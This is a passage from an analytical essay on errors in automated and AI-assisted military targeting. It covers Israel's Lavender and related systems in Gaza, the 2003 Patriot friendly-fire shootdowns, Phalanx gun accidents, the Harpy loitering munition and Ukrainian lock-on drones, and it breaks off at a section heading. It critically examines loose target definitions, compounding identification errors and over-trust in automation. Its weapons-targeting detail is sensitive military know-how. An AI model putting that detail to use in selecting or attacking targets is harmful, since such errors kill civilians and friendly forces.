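This check can catch some errors, such as when a militant has given his phone to his wife, but it can't detect a wrong definition of a militant. If the definition wrongly includes police officers, a reviewer who hears a man's voice will approve a policeman's name just as they would a fighter's, so the approval is no evidence that the definition is right.

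More review time would not necessarily help. A reviewer could spend an hour confirming the man's identity and his job at a Hamas-run ministry, and still miss the mistake if the army's guidance treats ministry employees as operatives. Altiorem, summarising a legal article by Emelie Andersin, makes a similar point about facial recognition, which may help to verify a person's identity but cannot determine their legal status. The reviewer has to find out what the man does and assess whether he belongs to an organised armed group or takes a direct part in hostilities, which is the legal test.

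### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the officers' account. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it was not a list of people eligible for attack. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Israel has also likened the system to a glorified Excel sheet, although a spreadsheet can also sort people by score and cut the list off at 80.

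*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), which the military last updated in October 2026, is the fullest official account. It states that a person's presence in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for treating them as a target. It says that an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF accepts that Gospel suggests objects that may have a military use, but says analysts must examine the basis for each suggestion.

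Much of this concerns what the rules require, whereas the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if the army relaxed or ignored its rules in the first weeks of the war. The ban on using Lavender as the sole basis would achieve little by itself, because a high score and a male voice arguably count as two bases. The requirement for an independent examination is much stronger, but the officers say they did not have to meet it.

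The two sides contradict each other on whether software predicted who was a militant. The IDF told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that tries to do this. But in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a tool that detected "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and he stressed that people make the final decisions. +972 does not report that he named Lavender, and he was discussing an operation in May 2021, so the tool may have been a separate program. Even so, the lecture makes the denial hard to accept, though it doesn't show how carefully people checked the results in 2023.

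### What later reporting adds

Later reporting supports the existence of these systems better than it supports the figures. Sophia Goodfriend writes in the London Review of Books that her own sources confirmed that the army had used Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy? widely in Gaza. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that Gospel could quickly generate hundreds of additional targets and that senior officers had debated the quality of the intelligence. According to GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* (2026), US officials who had analysed Israel's methods told the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson that they saw no breach of the law of war but thought Israel was moving towards more autonomous targeting. None of these accounts appears to offer a second measurement of the error rate.

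Abraham returned to the subject in *NAZA*, a documentary he directed with Rachel Szor and named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. They interviewed 24 soldiers over three years. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in an article about the film, also titled *NAZA*, that they had already published some of the testimonies as news reports. The 24 may therefore include some of the six officers from 2024, so the film cannot be counted as fully independent confirmation. Much of the scholarship relies on the same press reports, and this repetition can make the evidence look broader than it is.

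Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the military answered the film point by point in October 2026. The military argued that the interviewees usually knew only the early intelligence stages of targeting and were speculating about the rest. That is a fair objection to their claims about final approvals. It matters less for their claims about wrong names, because by the IDF's account intelligence officers identify the targets, and the staff who plan the strikes have to build on their work.

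In Ynet's *IDF: Hundreds of Gaza targets rejected to protect civilians and hostages*, Israeli defence sources said officers had disqualified hundreds of potential targets during approval, which is some evidence that the later stages do stop strikes. The sources said the reasons were excessive harm to civilians and the possible presence of hostages. Both reasons concern the people around the target, so neither would help someone the software had wrongly marked as a militant.

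### Labels, cut-offs and phones

The mistakes the officers described have different causes, and fixing one may do nothing for the others. Some began with how the developers labelled people as militants in Lavender's training data. A source who had worked with the data science team told +972 that this data included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry. The software would then have looked for other people who communicated as they did. Raising the cut-off might not remove these people, because a rescue worker who closely resembles those in the training data could score 95. The developers would have to correct the labels and retrain the software.

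A cut-off that is too low adds wrong names even if every label is correct. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarianism, similarly treats loose definitions of a target as separate from the 10 per cent error margin. In practice, a low cut-off and bad labels are easy to confuse. B. said that when officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began producing police and civil defence workers, the same kinds of people that bad labels would produce. If the wrong names cluster just above the cut-off, it is probably too low, but if they are also common among the highest scores, the labels are the more likely cause. Staff would also need to test a new sample each time they moved the cut-off.

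Other mistakes arose in linking a person to a phone and a home. According to B., most of Lavender's errors occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, whom the air force then bombed at home. If the militant was a proper target, the specification was correct and this was an identification error, which better labels would not prevent.

Striking people at home adds another chance of error. Where's Daddy? could track hundreds of people, and one officer told +972 that he had once added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Balmer (2026) reports in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* that, according to officers in the film, the words "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, were enough to trigger a strike. But a father who has come home can go out again before the bomb lands.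 +972 found that on several occasions a house was bombed when the target was not inside, because officers had not checked in real time. Abraham and Szor write that this happened in many cases, but give no count.

Most of the people who died in these strikes were not on any list. Two officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, while the IDF denies ever authorising a fixed number. If the officers are right, the army had accepted those deaths in advance, and they would have occurred even if Lavender had made no mistakes.

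Errors in the list, the phone and the home also compound. Suppose nine in ten people on the list are militants, nine in ten phones are still with their owners, and nine in ten owners are at home when the bomb lands. If these errors are independent, only about 73 strikes in 100 kill the militant they were meant for, although an officer who knew only the list's error rate would expect 90. Confirming who is in the house just before a strike would prevent many of the other 27. It would not save a rescue worker mislabelled as a militant, because the officer would find the person on the list at home.

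## A class description that was too broad: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A loose description can put the wrong people on a target list, as Lavender's reportedly did in Gaza. It can also cause an air defence system to mislabel an aircraft, and the system's operators may have only a minute to notice. On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the US-led invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. Two days later an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

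The Tornado shootdown is the clearest case of a faulty class description, because the British inquiry examined both the description and the people who relied on it.

### How Patriot labels what it tracks

Patriot defends troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, several launchers and a crewed control station. A computer classifies each radar track using stored criteria. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude, angle of descent and whether the object is flying in a pair. The lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal also counts towards a hostile label. The computer shows the crew a symbol for the class that fits the track.

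For ballistic missiles, the computer also predicts the point of impact. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that crews chose not to fire at six Iraqi missiles in 2003 because of where they were likely to land.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes Patriot's two operating modes. The operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode but only on the loop in automatic mode, when Patriot fires unless someone stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, has written the most detailed public account of its crews.

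The computer labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. A Patriot battery is an obvious target for such a missile because its radar has to transmit to work.

### Tornado ZG710

The Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at nearly 18,000 feet when the missile hit it at 23:48 GMT, or 2:48 a.m. local time. The fullest public official account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a six-page summary of the Royal Air Force (RAF) inquiry.

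The battery's main job was to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles, but its rules of engagement also let it fire in self-defence. Its computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were "very broad" because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado matched them as it started descending towards the base. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

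The real criteria are not public, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose anti-radiation missiles worldwide descend at 250 to 1,200 metres a second, and Iraq's descend at 700 to 900. A jet descending at 260 metres a second would fit the worldwide range but would be far too slow to be an Iraqi missile.

The Tornado's approach may have strengthened the resemblance. McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), calls it a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the base and then dives. The Ministry of Defence says only that the pilot was following the published speeds and heights. It adds that whoever wrote those procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

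The battery queried the Tornado by IFF and got no answer. Coalition aircraft used two military codes, the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, so the board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault. The most likely cause was a type of power failure that the cockpit display might not show.

The battery could not use Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor, and McCarthy calls Mode 1 a double-check on Mode 4. That check may have been weak, because if the power failure silenced the whole IFF system, the Tornado would not have answered in either mode.

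The RAF had missed the fault when the Tornado departed. Ground crew checked Mode 4 before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly queried departing aircraft did not report a problem. But there is no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any IFF query during its mission. McCarthy suggests that the missile unit may have failed to query the aircraft or to notice the missing reply. The RAF had in effect assumed that the equipment worked because no one reported a problem. A few hours later, the Patriot computer treated the Tornado's failure to reply as a sign that it was an enemy.

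Information from outside the battery could have exposed the mistake. The Cove reports that the other Tornado's IFF was working. If the crew had known that two British jets were coming home together, they would have had good reason to doubt that one of them was a missile. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had had a wider picture of the airspace.

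McCarthy doubts that the radio link would have been fast enough for the crew to ask about one aircraft during what looked like an attack. If that doubt is right, the crew needed the wider picture on their screen before the symbol appeared.

### One minute or three

Accounts of how long the crew had differ because they measure different periods. The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove repeats that figure but also says that three minutes passed between the computer classifying the Tornado and the missile destroying it. The longer period includes the repeated IFF query, the decision, the launch and the missile's flight, but neither source breaks it down further. A Patriot missile travels at well over a kilometre a second, so the flight probably took less than a minute, which leaves some of the time unexplained.

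The one-minute limit depended on the label being right. A crew that waited while a real anti-radiation missile approached could have lost its radar and perhaps some of its people. But waiting was best if the label was wrong. The board found that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Ministry of Defence says that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training used generic threats and did not focus on Iraqi weapons or on recognising false alarms. A person decided to fire on ZG710, but the only independent evidence available was an unanswered IFF query.

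### How a crew can follow the rules and shoot down a friend

US Central Command's investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and that nobody had been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). On the same day, Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the missile criteria were too wide and the rules of engagement "not sufficiently robust".

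The crew followed its procedure and still shot down a British jet, because the criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The rules allowed the crew to fire at an incoming anti-radiation missile, and the computer labelled the jet as one. The crew saw the label, sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired. An inquiry that compares a crew's actions with its instructions will not find this kind of mistake, because the mistake is in the instructions.

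The Ministry of Defence agreed that the crew complied with the rules, but the two sides differed in emphasis. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF, while the British also listed the criteria, the rules and the training. Central Command was right that an IFF reply would have saved the aircraft, as the RAF board also said. But IFF equipment sometimes fails, and if the criteria also fit an ordinary descent towards an air base, each failure can put another friendly aircraft at risk.

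The shootdown therefore resulted from both a specification error and a technical failure. Criteria that matched only Iraq's missiles would probably have prevented it even without an IFF reply, but the British summary does not give enough detail to confirm this.

It is harder to establish who should have tightened the criteria. McCarthy writes that the crew could have entered narrower values by hand, using tables on their screens, and that battalion headquarters could have sent instructions over the radio. The Ministry of Defence doesn't mention this option. Even if it existed, few crews may have known enough to use it. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper from the U.S. Army's air defence school, describes general knowledge of these tables and their effect on the air battle as "minimal".

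A crew also had good reason not to change the values on its own. With narrower criteria, the system could miss a missile that Iraq had acquired secretly, and the crew would be the first to suffer. Headquarters was better placed to decide, since it had the intelligence on Iraqi weapons and could apply one set of values to every battery. Aegis crews set their own doctrine statements, but a captain has far more authority over a ship than a young Patriot crew has over the Army's missile criteria.

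### The F-16 near Najaf

On 24 March, two days after a Patriot crew had mistaken a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, the Associated Press reported the next day.

The pilot had apparently mistaken the Patriot for an Iraqi missile system, which would be a human identification error. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the Patriot crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic, but it gives no source, so the claim deserves little weight. If it is true, nobody was at the controls to notice that the radar was tracking a friendly aircraft.

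The pilot had a few seconds to weigh the chance that the radar was American against the chance that a missile was about to launch. The Tornado's loss the day before, local time, may have made even an American radar seem threatening, but no public account records whether the pilot had heard about it.

### The F/A-18 near Karbala

In his last email home, which UPI (2003) described after his death, Nathan White wrote that avoiding Patriots was one of his main concerns. More than 1,000 aircraft were flying over Iraq each day.

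On 2 April White was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk when he passed near Karbala, where Patriot batteries were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. One battery reported an Iraqi missile to the Information Coordination Center, the area's air defence headquarters, where staff marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was heading for its own position and the troops nearby. Two Patriot missiles then destroyed White's aircraft.

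Each report made the others more believable. Central Command found that operators in all three places grew "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Their confidence would have been justified if their errors had been independent. If three units each wrongly report a missile once in 100 cases, for unrelated reasons, all three will be wrong together once in a million cases. But if the same cause produces all their errors, they will be wrong together once in 100 cases, so the second and third reports add no evidence.

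Hawley's account suggests there was such a cause. He writes that the computer displayed a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The launcher fired PAC-3 missiles, a new type with its own seeker that destroys a target by hitting it directly. Because there was no ballistic missile, the seeker found the F/A-18 instead. Hawley doesn't say where the interference came from or whether it affected both batteries. If the same interference reached both, their agreement was a common-cause failure.

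According to the Post, Central Command's summary says that the batteries detected White's jet and mistook it for a missile. It does not explain how operators confused an aircraft with something so much faster. Hawley explains the error by saying that the track did not come from the jet. His account seems more likely, and he had discussed the case with the Army's investigators, but he was writing 14 years later and published none of the radar data.

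The remedy depends on which account is correct. If White's jet met the criteria for a ballistic missile, the criteria were too broad, as they had been for the Tornado. If interference created the track, narrower criteria might not have helped, because a false track can have the same speed and descent as a real missile. Warnings from other batteries that had seen false tracks might have been more useful. The U.S. Army's paper says that sites across the region did not share information about the anomalies they experienced, although it does not say what the anomalies were.

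### "Bring your launchers to ready"

Hawley reports that after the Tornado's loss, commanders had tried to prevent another by having batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody brought a launcher back to ready. Commanders wanted a "second look" at each track before it could fire.

When the missile track appeared near Karbala, the tactical director at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare the launchers. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush what it meant.

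The Post writes that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which sounds like a deliberate decision to fire. Central Command's wording is closer to Hawley's account. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of an NBC report, quotes the finding that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and that someone violated the procedures for doing so. The quotation suggests that the change of status led directly to the launch, though it doesn't show what the director intended.

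By Hawley's account, the standby rule had a serious flaw because the action that prepared the launcher also released the interceptor. The rule was supposed to give people time to think between seeing a track and firing at it. A separate command to fire would have let the director prepare the launcher without firing. It might still not have saved White, since everyone involved was becoming more certain that the track was a real missile.

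An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight. White's father said in interviews that the missile destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds after launch. That left hardly any time to recognise an unintended launch, work out that the track was false and send an abort command. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

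### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in the war. Its full report is classified, but the published summary calls the missile defence "a substantial success". Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending. Crews fired at all nine, destroyed eight and probably destroyed the ninth.

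Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. Some 60 batteries were operating, and together they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The board pointed out that with so many observations, even a very rare fault could cause a shootdown.

The error rate differs greatly depending on whether it is measured per flight or per engagement. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, which a commander might consider tolerable in a major war. But crews engaged only 11 objects, nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18 per cent of their engagements were wrong. The second rate is more relevant to a crew that sees a missile symbol and needs to know how often the symbol is right.

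Patriot's anti-radiation missile labels may have been even less likely to be correct. The board's summary mentions no Iraqi attack with such a missile. If there were none, Patriot was wrong every time it gave an incoming track that label, however well its computer could have recognised a real one.

The board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically and its crews were trained to trust the software, an approach much better suited to a heavy missile attack than to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended fixing IFF, connecting the systems better and giving operators more control. It also suggested safe corridors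 for returning aircraft.

Of these, more operator control seems the least likely to have prevented the Tornado shootdown. A crew had already made the decision to fire. Without an IFF reply or a wider view of the airspace, a second or third person in the control station would probably have agreed. More control would have been more useful near Karbala, if Hawley is right that the launch was unintended.

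### Crews who learned to trust the computer

Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode back to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Firing quickly made sense for Safeguard, and it was unlikely to meet many friendly aircraft at that altitude. Patriot works much lower, where airliners and returning jets fly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, crews were told not to use automatic mode.

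That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was pleased with the results. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but they did little to reduce the Army's confidence. The Army then staffed Patriot crews with less experienced soldiers and gave them less training.

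The training that remained focused on certifying crews. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the "rote drills", in which crews learned to carry out a procedure quickly but got little practice in questioning what they saw. The U.S. Army's paper also says that the focus on one set of qualification exercises limited units' ability to do their actual jobs.

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane asked Army researchers how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the resulting study, concluded that people are poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment, and that they lose the habit of running the engagement themselves. Operators of automated systems may need more training than their predecessors, because they must understand how the software produces its results before they can spot a wrong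 one. He argues that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if someone is at the controls.

Better training might have saved the Tornado, but it looks like a partial remedy. A crew that knew the criteria covered missiles from around the world might have compared the aircraft's speed with that of Iraq's missiles and held fire. But the comparison would have taken part of the minute available, and the crew would still have faced the consequences of being wrong. Hawley calls reliable human supervision of a complex automated system an unreasonable expectation in many respects, which strengthens the case for correcting the criteria before anyone has to use them.

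Hawley can fairly claim to have seen the problem coming. He warned against routine use of automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and he recalls one of the Army's investigators later telling him that the paper had "predicted everything" that happened to Patriot in 2003. However, a general warning about automation is easier to get right than a prediction about a particular aircraft. He acknowledges that specialists in his field can foresee what kinds of error will occur, but not when or how many.

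### What changed, and whether it worked

Commanders and engineers changed several things after the shootdowns, and the evidence on whether the changes worked is thin.

| Change | When | What is known about the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers stay on standby until commanders have taken a second look. | Between the Tornado and the F/A-18 | By Hawley's account, the order to leave standby launched the missiles that killed White. |
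| The RAF adjusts its IFF checks before take-off. | 2003, almost immediately after the Tornado, according to The Cove | No figures on missed faults appear to be public. |
| The Air Force must authorise every Patriot shot. | After the F/A-18 | Patriot did not fire again in the war, but no more Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived. |
| The RAF commander calls for an answered IFF query after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. | The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that work was under way. | No results appear to be public. |
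| The Army adds oversight of firing decisions and trains crews on incidents like those of 2003. | After the war | Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests. |

As far as the public record shows, the early changes did not narrow the missile criteria. Standby slowed firing but did not change how the system labelled targets. It might have helped the Tornado, since even a short delay would probably have given the computer time to reclassify the aircraft. It was less useful against a false ballistic missile track, because staff had no friendly aircraft on the screen to recognise.

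The Air Force's control over firing was a much stronger measure. Patriot crews lost the authority to fire even in self-defence, which would have stopped the shot at the Tornado unless an Air Force officer had approved it. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, and the Army and Air Force were fortunate that Iraq had no more of them to fire. Hawley writes that removing this authority in effect took Patriot "out of the fight", and that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

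The lack of further shootdowns after the restriction is weak evidence that it worked. There were two shootdowns in the 30 days of war, and about 17 days remained after the second. If the average rate had stayed the same, the chance of no further shootdowns in those 17 days would have been roughly one in three. A rule that prevents nearly all firing will also prevent friendly fire, even if the system has become no better at recognising friendly aircraft.

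The training changes address the cause more directly. Instructors now tell crews that the system is sometimes wrong and show them how to query its labels. But Hawley reports that courses were not substantially longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. He gives no error rates, so the mistakes may have become rarer in the 14 years after the shootdowns.

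Wartime losses are too few to measure an improvement, and the three F-15Es that went down over Kuwait in 2026 cannot show whether there was one while the weapon involved remains unconfirmed. Simulators could provide better evidence. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, wrote in its assessment of Patriot's 2004 and 2005 tests that evaluating a whole battalion requires simulators loaded with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. Such a test could simulate 41,000 friendly flights and nine missiles, with IFF switched off on some of the aircraft, and count how many friendly aircraft the crews shot down under the old and new criteria.

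## Weapons that fire on a match: Phalanx, Harpy and newer drones

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to question its computer. Some weapons, once switched on, attack whatever matches their class description without giving anyone time to question the match. That description is therefore the last human input on what they may attack.

The US Navy tested the Phalanx gun at sea in 1977, and Israel Aerospace Industries has sold the Harpy, which searches for radars, since the 1990s. Drones that pick their own targets are more recent, and most of the evidence about them comes from people who build them or use them in combat.

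### How Phalanx comes to fire

Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun with its own radars. Navies mount it on ships as a last defence against missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists the jobs it does by itself, including searching, evaluating threats, tracking, firing, assessing the kill and ceasing fire. Separate systems usually share those jobs.

A search radar sweeps the area around the ship and detects moving objects. In the usual description of Phalanx, the computer ignores objects that are moving away, are outside a set speed range, or are on course to miss the ship. It passes the rest to a second radar, which tracks the object closely while the gun turns towards it. In automatic mode the gun opens fire as soon as the object is within reach. The radar follows both the target and the outgoing rounds so that the computer can correct its aim, and the gun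 stops when the computer classifies the target as destroyed. In manual mode the computer does the same work up to the point of firing, then recommends firing, and an operator decides.

The class description is therefore roughly any object that is fast, close and approaching the ship. It does not cover nationality, and Phalanx does not make IFF queries of its own. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Phalanx will automatically engage high-speed, low-level aircraft as well as missiles, so a friendly jet flying low towards the ship fits the description about as well as an enemy one.

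This description works well for a warship alone at sea, because very few harmless things fly fast and low straight at it. It works much less well when friendly ships and aircraft are nearby, as they were in both accidents below.

### USS Jarrett, 1991

On 25 February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions ashore, supported by the frigate USS Jarrett and several British ships. Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at the group, and a British destroyer shot it down. The Missouri's crew had switched its four Phalanx guns from standby to automatic, but they did not fire. The Jarrett's Phalanx did not fire either, because the missile was out of range, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*.

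That afternoon another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke ashore and warned the group that a missile was probably on its way. The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that draws missiles away from a ship. The chaff fell between the two American ships. The Jarrett's Phalanx, already in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of its 20-millimetre rounds hit the Missouri.

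If The War Zone's account is correct, the main fault was in the target description. The gun engaged something that was not a missile, and no rule stopped it from firing with a friendly ship behind the target. It would not have fired without the mode setting, but that setting was a reasonable choice for a crew that had just received a missile warning. The gun needed no order from anyone on the Jarrett to fire at the chaff, so a mistaken order was not the cause. Exeter's false alarm, a human identification error, had led the Missouri to launch the chaff.

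It is harder to explain why the gun engaged chaff at all. Chaff slows down quickly and drifts with the wind, so it should not look fast for long. The speed limits may have been loose enough to include chaff, which would be a specification error. The radar may instead have mismeasured the cloud's movement, which would be a technical failure. Somebody could also have fired the gun by hand, although there is no public evidence of that.

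A temporary block on firing towards the Missouri would have protected it whichever of these happened, as long as the block also applied to manual fire. But both ships were moving, so a person or the system would have had to keep updating the blocked direction. The block would also have left a gap in the Jarrett's defence, on the side where a missile aimed at the Missouri might appear.

### Yugiri, 1996

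On 4 June 1996, during RIMPAC, a large naval exercise in the Pacific, an American A-6E Intruder was towing a gunnery target past the Japanese destroyer Yugiri. The ship's Phalanx shot down the aircraft instead of the target. Both aviators ejected, and the Yugiri's crew rescued them.

Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, an entry based on unofficial sources, gives the Intruder's altitude as 700 feet and its speed as 340 knots, with the target 5.5 to 6 kilometres behind it. The target was two metres long and 18 centimetres across, so the aircraft was far larger, and it would have come within range first. At 340 knots, the target would have reached any point 31 to 34 seconds after the aircraft. Whoever released the gun had to wait for the Intruder to pass out of range and then act within about half a minute.

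A Japanese navy official first suggested a mechanical problem, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996), and the two navies stopped the ships from using live ammunition while they investigated. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that in October Japanese investigators blamed errors by the gunnery officer and the captain. The usual account is that the officer gave the order to fire too early, while the aircraft was still within the gun's range.

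On that account, the order was at fault and the gun had not malfunctioned. The Intruder fitted the description of a low, fast, approaching object. That description was correct for the gun's usual purpose of defending the ship, but it could not distinguish an aircraft from the target behind it, so the crew had to do so by timing the order to fire. An order that is safe only during a particular half-minute is easy to mistime. A lock that kept the gun from firing until the aircraft had passed would have been a better safeguard than an officer's judgement.

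*Last line of defense*, a page by Phalanx's maker, RTX, says that the later Block 1B version has an infrared camera that helps operators track and identify a target by eye before engaging it. An operator with a camera could probably have told an Intruder from a two-metre target. The camera is less useful against a real missile, because the crew may have only seconds and will probably leave the gun in automatic mode.

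### Harpy and "an emitting radar"

Harpy is a loitering munition, a small pilotless aircraft with a warhead that can circle over an area until it finds something to attack. Before launch, its users program the area to search and the kinds of radar signal to look for. A crew launches it from a canister on a truck, and it flies to the area. When its receiver picks up a matching signal, it dives at the source and explodes. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy can break off and resume its search.

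The Harpy's users don't have to know beforehand that a radar is there. If a Harpy strikes a friendly radar because that radar also matches its programmed signals, the weapon has worked as specified. The F-16 pilot near Najaf, by contrast, misjudged one particular Patriot radar.

"An emitting radar" describes an air defence site fairly well, because a missile battery has to transmit to aim most of its weapons and few civilian objects produce similar signals. But it leaves out several facts that a targeting officer would want to know.

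A well-chosen list of signals can distinguish enemy radars from friendly ones if the two sides use different equipment. Iraq had no Patriots, so a list of Iraqi radar types would have excluded the Patriot radar near Najaf. This method fails in Ukraine, where both armies use Soviet-designed S-300 and Buk air defence systems. It also fails for captured radars, which keep their old signals.

The description also leaves out where the radar is and who is near it. A truck-mounted radar transmits the same signal in an empty field as it does beside a block of flats. An officer looking at a photograph could see the flats and call off the attack, but the original Harpy homes in on radar signals and has no camera. Israel Aerospace Industries later added a camera and an operator link in a related weapon, the Harop, so that a person can look at the target before the dive.

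Planners can supply some of the missing facts through their choice of search area. If the area is a stretch of desert with one enemy battery in it, "an emitting radar" is probably specific enough. But the planners' information goes out of date while the Harpy circles. A truck carrying the radar at an average of 40 kilometres an hour can move 80 kilometres in two hours, and it may stop in a village. Planners who checked the area that morning would then have approved an attack on a village they had not checked.

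Little is public about what Harpys have hit in combat, so these are weaknesses of the description and not a record of wrongful strikes.

### Drones that follow a chosen object

Most of the small attack drones in Ukraine whose makers advertise AI have a much narrower function than Harpy. A pilot chooses an object, and software keeps the drone pointed at it. The drones need this software because jamming often cuts the radio link in the last part of the flight.

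*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a CSIS study based on interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, describes a widely used system called VGI-9. The pilot flies the drone to the area, searches the video for a target and confirms it by eye. The pilot then switches on the lock, and the drone flies itself to the selected point. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections. A company called The Fourth Law sells a $50 to $100 module that draws a red square around the chosen vehicle and follows it.

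With these systems, a person still specifies a single object as the target, seconds before the strike. If the pilot locks on to an ambulance by mistake, the software will follow it. The software can also err by switching to a similar vehicle when two pass each other. Both would be identification errors, and each would affect one drone.

A pilot who loses the video link after lock-on also loses the chance to reconsider. Suppose a drone locks on to a parked truck from a kilometre away and flies at 100 kilometres an hour. It takes 36 seconds to arrive, long enough for a child to walk up to the truck. With a working link, the pilot might see the child and steer away.

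Some software does slightly more than follow a target. In the Reuters report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex said that his system had learned to recognise motorcycles, cars and other vehicles, and that if he marks a point while approaching a car, the drone adjusts to the car. He mentioned a distance of two to three kilometres, which is probably the drone's distance from the car, not the size of the correction.

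That adjustment helps because pilots can't easily place a marker exactly on a distant car through bad video. It also changes the specification from "this spot" to "the vehicle near this spot". These are equivalent on an empty road, but in a car park the software has to select one of several vehicles, and the pilot may lose the link before finding out which one it selected.

### Drones that choose among objects

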